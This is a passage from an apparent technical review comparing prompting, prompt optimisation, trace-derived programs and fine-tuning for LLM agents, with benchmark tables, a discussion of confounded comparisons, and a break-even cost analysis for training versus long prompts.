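The new method turns the traces into a program without updating model weights. Claude 5 Opus identified 37 recurring operations in the traces, such as checking whether a problem is fixed. Each operation became a narrow question for a small model called Granite, with code to check the answer. A search procedure combined these operations with rules that another Claude model extracted from the traces. The telecom rules include reading a setting before changing it and restarting the device after a reset. The program writes the agent's reasoning in telecom and tool-search tasks, and checks the agent's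 proposed actions in retail tasks.

Because the program adds about a hundred Granite calls per task, the researchers included two baselines that use a similar number of tokens without the program. In one, Granite plans and criticises each action in a ReAct-style loop. In the other, the agent proposes five responses and Granite picks one. The table gives success rates in percent for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 3 Nano and 3 Super, in that order.

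| Method | Retail | Telecom | Tool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 75.4 / 64.0 / 79.8 | 47.4 / 36.8 / 51.8 | 42.1 / 45.3 / 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 72.8 / 76.3 / 86.0 | 47.4 / 50.9 / 50.0 | 44.2 / 43.2 / 56.8 |
| GEPA prompt | 79.8 / 71.9 / 80.7 | 51.8 / 54.4 / 57.9 | 46.3 / 44.2 / 40.0 |
| ReAct loop, equal tokens | 71.9 / 64.0 / 69.3 | 32.5 / 28.1 / 28.1 | 16.8 / 17.9 / 23.2 |
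| Best of five, equal tokens | 82.5 / – / 83.3 | 55.3 / – / 46.5 | 42.1 / – / 58.9 |
| Program | 82.5 / 83.3 / 79.8 | 94.4 / 93.3 / 93.3 | 50.5 / 45.3 / 54.7 |

Averaged over all nine cells, the plain prompt scores 52.9 percent, while fine-tuning and GEPA both score 58.6. A comparison with only the plain prompt would have shown a gain of almost six points from fine-tuning, but optimising the prompt produces the same gain. Apart from the program's telecom scores, the figures come from single runs, so a difference of less than about ten points in any one cell could be due to chance.

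In retail, one of the two equal-token baselines, choosing the best of five responses, did about as well as the program, so extra computation may explain the program's gains there. In telecom, both baselines did far worse than the program.

The telecom result is too large to be chance, but the traces didn't produce all of it. The search started from a program the researchers had written by hand, which already brought Lightning to 68.4 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised that program without the traces or the 37 operations, Lightning reached 75.4 percent. The full method added the remaining 19 points of its 47-point lead over fine-tuning. The fine-tuned and GEPA agents had no hand-written procedure to start from. Putting that procedure into the agent's prompt as text would have been a useful extra baseline.

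Bhat and colleagues trained one version on the teacher's reasoning and another on its tool calls alone, but they report benchmark scores for only one fine-tuned version of each model. Their study therefore can't show which kind of training was better.

### Separating the prompt from the weights

Since prompting changes the text $e$ in front of the history and fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$, a developer who cares only about results can look for the best combination:

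$$\max_{\theta,\, e} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta, e)\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward. The best pair can't do worse than the best prompt for the original weights, or the best weights for the original prompt, because the search includes both. In this sense the two methods aren't rivals, and a contest between them answers a narrower question than a developer usually has.

To find out what each contributes, researchers need four agents. The shopping experiment in *Customer-R1* included all four, with these percentages of correctly predicted actions:

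| | Acts at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Trained by imitation | 32.0 | 35.1 |

Reasoning adds 3.2 points without training and 3.1 with it. Training adds about 28 points with or without reasoning, so the two effects are almost independent here. If the researchers had compared only a prompted model that reasons with a trained model that doesn't, they would have found a difference of 24.7 points, the effect of training minus that of reasoning.

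Comparing four agents still leaves two effects combined if the trained model that reasons also learned from traces containing reasoning. The lower right cell then reflects both learning from those traces and writing thoughts during the test. Testing each trained model with and without written reasoning would separate the two effects.

How the researchers produced each cell also matters. Tiwari and colleagues alternated between improving the prompts with GEPA and training the weights with rewards. On the hard HoVer task, the resulting weights and prompt together scored 21.2 percent. The weights alone scored 11.6 percent and the prompt alone 10.6, but the weights-only score understates what training can achieve, because those weights had always trained with evolving prompts and did badly without them. Weights trained with an ordinary prompt scored 16.4 percent, and optimising the prompt afterwards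 raised that to 19.3. The optimised prompt added about 8 points to the original model but only 3 to the separately trained one, which means that much of the improvement from the two methods overlaps.

How much of the improvement comes from updating the weights also depends on the task. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement, from 20.0 to 47.2 percent, came from updating the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the base model being poor at following instructions.

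Another way to combine prompting and fine-tuning is to train a model with examples in its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained with random examples gains little from relevant ones later, while a model trained with very similar examples tends to copy their answers and does worse when no close match is available. Training with a mix of the two kinds avoided both problems.

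### When training pays for itself

If a prompted agent and a fine-tuned one do equally well, cost can decide between them. Fine-tuning has a large one-off cost, while long prompts and written reasoning add a smaller cost to every task. Bhat and colleagues use a common approximation, in which a model with $P$ active parameters needs $2P$ operations to process a token in use and $6P$ to train on one. If training processes $T$ tokens, counting repeats, and saves $\Delta$ tokens per task, the costs are equal after $n$ tasks:

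$$6PT = 2P\,\Delta\,n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{3T}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a household task takes 20 steps. The prompted agent has 2,000 tokens of examples in its prompt and writes a 100-token thought at every step, while the fine-tuned agent needs neither. If the prompted agent reprocesses its whole input at each step, it processes 40,000 tokens of examples, writes 2,000 tokens of thoughts, and rereads 19,000 tokens of earlier thoughts, for a total of 61,000 extra tokens per task. If the system stores what it has already processed and can reuse it with no further computation, the total is only 4,000 extra tokens.

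For the cost of training, the figures that Bhat and colleagues report imply about 43 million tokens for one run and 890 million for all 24 runs in a search for good settings. These are the numbers of tasks at which fine-tuning breaks even:

| Training cost | Without stored computation | With stored computation |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 2,100 | 32,000 |
| All 24 runs | 44,000 | 670,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of more than 300, depending on two details that papers often leave out. A fine-tuned agent that still writes thoughts would save only the cost of the examples in the prompt, which raises the figure for one run to about 3,200 or 65,000 tasks. Prompting can also have a one-off cost, which should be subtracted from the cost of training. For example, Agrawal and colleagues spent 86 dollars running GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini on their six benchmarks.

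Whether fine-tuning saves tokens can depend on whether they are counted per task or per completed task. In Bhat and colleagues' measurements, the fine-tuned Nano model used about 7,000 more tokens per task than the model with the plain prompt, so by that measure there would be no savings to offset its training. But it also completed more tasks, and it used roughly 138,000 tokens per completed retail or telecom task, compared with 160,000 for the model with the plain prompt. At that rate, the savings would offset a single training run after about 6,000 completed tasks.

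The base model also has to stay in use long enough to reach that number. A prompt can often be reused with a new model. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts they had optimised for Qwen3, and its average rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Fine-tuning changes the weights of one model, so a developer who replaces that model has to pay for the training again.
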